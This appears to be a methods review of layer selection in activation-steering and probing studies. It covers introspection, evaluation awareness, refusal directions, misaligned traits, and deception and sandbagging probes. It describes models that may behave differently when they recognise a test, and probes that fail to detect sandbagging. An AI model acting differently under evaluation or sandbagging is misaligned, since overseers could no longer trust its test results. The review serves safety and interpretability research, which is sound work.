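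A search over layers and strengths is very unlikely to have produced the 20% detection rate by luck. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the chance of ten or more successes in 50 trials is about 2 in a million, and luck would still be very unlikely if Lindsey had tried 100 settings. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the model can sometimes notice an injection, although 20% is the rate under the most favourable conditions found.

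Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that reusing a layer chosen for a different experiment can produce a false negative. Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologised and said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the text before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional. This worked best slightly past the middle of the model. It was not effective at the two-thirds layer, which had been best for noticing injections in the first experiment. Someone who had kept using that layer would have concluded that the model does not use its earlier activations in this task.

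Lindsey compared models using the best layer and strength for each. This avoids testing a model at a layer that suits a different one, but it favours models whose results are noisy. With 50 trials and a success rate of 20%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so differences of a few points between the weaker models could easily be due to chance.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts and comparing results across layers. The model detected injections most often when they were made in the middle layers. When the researchers began its reply with a statement that it had detected a concept, its accuracy in naming the concept kept rising as injections moved towards the late layers, where a vector can directly promote the word. The researchers used layer 37 of 62, where the model most often both detected the injection and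 named the concept. That layer is a compromise between the two abilities, and a study of either one alone might reasonably use another layer.

One of the paper's main results held when the researchers changed the injection layer from 37 to 29. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without steering. With concepts injected at layer 37, replacing the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. The same MLP had the largest effect with injection at layer 29. Agreement across two injection layers is much stronger evidence of where the mechanism is than a result from one layer would be.

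Detection rates can also be low for reasons unrelated to depth, so a poor result is ambiguous even at a well-chosen layer. At a lower steering strength, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The instruction-tuned model had apparently learned to deny having internal states.

The layer used for reading matters as well as the one used for injecting. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an earlier injection weakened in the final layers of all three larger models it tested, and peaked at later layers in deeper models. The models could deny an injection in their written answers while their token probabilities still showed signs of it, so a researcher who relied only on the answers could miss the effect.

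### Awareness of being evaluated

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for this recognition in six open models. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then tested at every layer whether the direction separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark they had not used to compute the direction.

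Every model had a layer with an AUROC above 0.7, but several other layers fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. Averaging over all the tokens gave about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. An AUROC of 0.3 means that the probe separates the two classes but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing its direction would give 0.7. An alarm threshold chosen on two other benchmarks therefore did worse than guessing on MASK. Reporting only the best layer would be accurate but would hide that a probe elsewhere in the same model could have its sign reversed on new data.

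Heidari and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline when they checked whether models mentioned being tested more often on prompts that the probe rated as more test-like. The probe's highest rank correlation across all models and layers was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. They found the highest correlation for random directions in the same way. It was 0.134 in Qwen3-32B, and it exceeded the probe's in four of the six models, which casts doubt on whether the probe's weak correlation reflects a real relationship. Searching over layers for the random directions too avoids comparing the best of many probe results with a typical random one.

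Heidari and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is less secure. They had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each steered response showed awareness of a test. Steering raised the average rating by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, and they conclude that the larger model has a much smaller steering range. But they scored steering from layer 0 to layer 28 of 32 in the 7B model, and only from layer 22 to layer 40 of 64 (relative depths of 0.34 to 0.63) in the 32B model. If the larger model responds best to steering at other layers, the comparison understates its steering range.

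Comparing the 32B results with only the 7B results at layers 12, 16 and 20, which cover nearly the same depths, would be a partial check that needs no new runs. If the gap disappeared, the original conclusion would have little support, and even if it persisted, the larger model could have a better layer that nobody tried.

The spacing of the tested layers also matters. Heidari and colleagues scored every fourth layer in the smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised the average by about 1.5, and the effect was concentrated in a narrow band of layers. In another model, a similar band could fall between two tested layers and be missed.

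*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) compares steering one layer with steering several. Steering single layers in three models changed their ability to tell test conversations from real ones by at most 0.017 AUROC. Steering layers 4, 9 and 15 together in Llama-3.1-8B lowered it by up to 0.123 and changed the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had none of these effects, so the change in Llama is probably specific to the direction. The paper also advises that a causal effect requires steering several layers. This doesn't follow, because the one-layer and three-layer tests used different models, and Llama might have responded just as strongly to steering layer 9 or 15 alone. Steering each of the three layers separately, with the total steering strength held constant, would show whether several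 layers are needed.

Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on 35 models and found that the best layer had a median depth of 0.46. In nearly every model, the probe had a higher AUROC than the model's own answers. They infer that models represent more about being tested than their answers express. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probe because its score is the best across all layers, while the answers get only one score. The two scores also come from different datasets.

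*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a more explicit selection rule. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a property they want to study. This one produced a telltale marker on 98.2% of benchmark questions and 4.4% of ordinary chats. The researchers tried steering eleven six-layer windows, each at strengths of 4%, 8% and 12% of the residual stream's median norm. They kept the setting that changed the marker rate most without moving accuracy more than 5 points from its unsteered level.

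The best range of layers depended on the direction of steering. For one vector, steering towards ordinary use worked best at layers 20 to 40 and lowered the marker rate on benchmark questions to 76.0%. Steering towards evaluation worked best at layers 8 to 28 and raised the rate on chats to 23.6%. Tuning the layers for only one direction could have understated the effect of the other. The 23.6% figure may be somewhat inflated, because it seems to come from the same 195 chats that the researchers used to choose among 33 settings. Its standard error is about 3 points, so luck could have added at most about 6 points to the 19-point rise.

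### Refusal and misaligned traits

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal. A single direction comes from a particular layer, so anyone repeating this kind of analysis needs a rule for choosing that layer. In general, the direction should affect refusal on prompts not used to build it and leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. It should also come from early enough in the network that it does more than promote or block stock phrases.

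A direction that meets these criteria is evidence that refusal can be controlled from that layer, but not that the model computes refusal only there. For example, Khan and colleagues' features raised refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at relative depths of both 0.47 and 0.72. The claim that a single direction controls refusal could therefore be true at many layers, while showing that refusal happens at layer 15 would require evidence that steering at other layers fails.

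Studies of misaligned traits more often risk false negatives. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for every behaviour. They report that steering towards misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation scored 71.3 out of 100 on average, slightly above the 69.4 for prompting the same model. Using another layer could hardly overturn the conclusion that steering can produce such traits, but a low score for an individual trait may only reflect the choice of layer. Bas and Novak cite better evidence that some behaviours are hard to steer from Tan and colleagues (2024), who found many behaviours unsteerable even after testing all layers and steering strengths.

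### Detecting deception and hallucination

A deception probe can fail on new data because it reads a poor layer or because it has learned a direction that does not generalize. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer a way to distinguish the two causes. They trained probes on roleplaying scenarios at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

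Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the sandbagging data at the same layer, and it scored 0.869 on held-out examples. The information was therefore present at layer 15, and the roleplaying probe had learned the wrong direction. In another test, they kept the roleplaying training data but restricted the probe to about 14 of the activations' 100 main directions of variation, chosen with the help of sandbagging examples. This raised its AUROC by 0.23 to 0.832, a far larger change than the differences between layers on most of Sadeghi and Becker's plateaus.

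The layer could still affect transfer, because a direction found at layer 10 or 20 might transfer better than the one at layer 15. Yoo and Skapars ran all their experiments at layer 15, which they chose from an earlier analysis where it had the best AUROC across domains. Bajwa and Poesio chose their deception layer using data from the same source as the training data. Plotting AUROC at every layer, separately for each new kind of deception, would show whether the layer that looks best in training also transfers best. Heidari and colleagues' curves for evaluation awareness suggest this would be worth doing.

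Reporting the best layer's score matters more when the claimed difference is small. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the best layer's AUROC for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and uses that same AUROC to choose the layer. The probes beat methods that compare several sampled answers by at least 0.367 in every combination. Picking the best of about 30 layers might add a few hundredths, which is too little to explain that advantage. The study also compares linear probes with small neural networks, and their scores differed by at most 0.01. The search over layers could easily produce a difference that small, so the results would not justify preferring either kind of probe.

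### The findings compared

| Finding | Layer, and how researchers chose it | Other layers reported | Would it hold at another layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Endogenous Resistance*: the 70B model resists more than smaller ones | 33 of 80, for clearer results | Layer 34 also tried in Gemma-2-27B | Existence is secure; the comparison is uncertain |
| Lindsey: Opus 4.1 notices injected concepts | About two thirds deep, highest success rate | Yes, a curve | Yes as an existence claim, but the 20% would change |
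| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: an MLP in layer 45 supports detection | Injection at 37 of 62, highest combined rate | Yes, including a repeat at layer 29 | Probably |
| Heidari and colleagues: Olmo3-7B is easier to steer than Olmo3-32B | Best of the tested layers | Yes, but over unequal ranges | Uncertain |
| Nayan and colleagues: steering must cover several layers | 4, 9 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B | Single layers, in other models | Not established |
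| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*: steering changes the marker rate | Best of 11 windows within an accuracy limit | Eleven windows searched | Yes, but the size depends on the window |
| Bas and Novak: some behaviours resist steering | 15 of 32, the same for all behaviours | No sweep | Uncertain for each weak behaviour |
| Yoo and Skapars: roleplaying probes transfer poorly to sandbagging | 15 of 32, from earlier work | No curve | Possibly, though layer 15 does contain the information |
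| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*: probes beat sampling methods | Best layer for each model and dataset | Yes, curves | Yes, at layers near the peak |

### Checks for a false negative

The most useful check is to plot the result across the whole depth of the model, using more than one steering strength at each layer. If compute limits how many layers can be tested, spacing them evenly across the model is better than testing many near the middle. The researcher can then test more layers where the curve rises.

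A negative result also needs a positive control. For a probe, the control can be a second probe trained on the target data at the same layer, as in Yoo and Skapars's test. For steering, it can be a vector for a different behaviour that is known to work at that layer. If the control also fails, the layer or the strength is the likely problem. If it works, the researcher has more reason to suspect the vector or to conclude that the behaviour is hard to steer.

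A layer that shows no effect in a small number of trials may still have one. Zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The resistance rate in Llama-3.3-70B was 3.8%, so a 50-trial test would miss it about one time in seven, even at the right layer.

### Checks for an inflated effect

Measuring at neighbouring layers is a quick first check, since a real effect at layer 20 usually appears in some form at layers 19 and 21. If the effect appears at only one layer, that is a reason to repeat the measurement with new examples. The effect may still be real, because some models change abruptly from one layer to the next, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does before layer 25.

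Random vectors of equal length test whether an effect comes from a vector's direction or from the disturbance that any vector of that length would cause. In Lindsey's experiment, random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. This pattern would have been harder to see if Lindsey had compared vectors of different lengths or used random vectors at only one strength. When the main result comes from the best of many layers, the random vectors should be searched over the same layers.

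Fixing the choice in advance keeps researchers from picking a layer for the result it gives. They can commit to a rule instead of a layer number, for example by taking the earliest layer whose validation score is within one standard error of the best. If the rule uses a selection score, they should check that rewording doesn't change its choice much, because rewording moved LayerNavigator's top layer by up to 17 positions. A layer fixed in advance can still be a poor choice, so researchers should report the full curve across layers alongside the main result.

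A fresh test set should contain new concepts or scenarios as well as new wordings, because a layer can work well for the concepts used to choose it but not for others. Reporting the median effect over a stated range of layers alongside the effect at the chosen layer would show how typical the result is.

### Checks for a wrong comparison

Comparisons between models should use the same selection rule, range of normalised depth and set of relative strengths for each model. Testing each model at a single layer of the same normalised depth is not enough, because it assumes that both models peak there. *How Far Can You Steer?* found this to be false for Llama and Qwen2.5.

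Choosing the best layer for each model avoids that assumption but gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. With 50 trials per layer, independent errors and a true rate of 20% at every layer, the best of 80 layers would score about 2 percentage points higher on average than the best of 32. Testing the same number of layers in each model removes this advantage. Both models' scores would still be biased upward because the best layer was picked, and running new trials at the chosen layers removes that bias.

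Plotting both curves against normalised depth shows the remaining problems. If one model's curve is higher at every depth, the comparison doesn't depend much on the layer. If the curves cross, the model that comes out ahead depends on where the researcher steers, and a single ranking would hide this. If one curve is still rising at the edge of the tested range, as could happen with a sweep that stops at a depth of 0.63, the researcher needs to test more layers before ranking the models.
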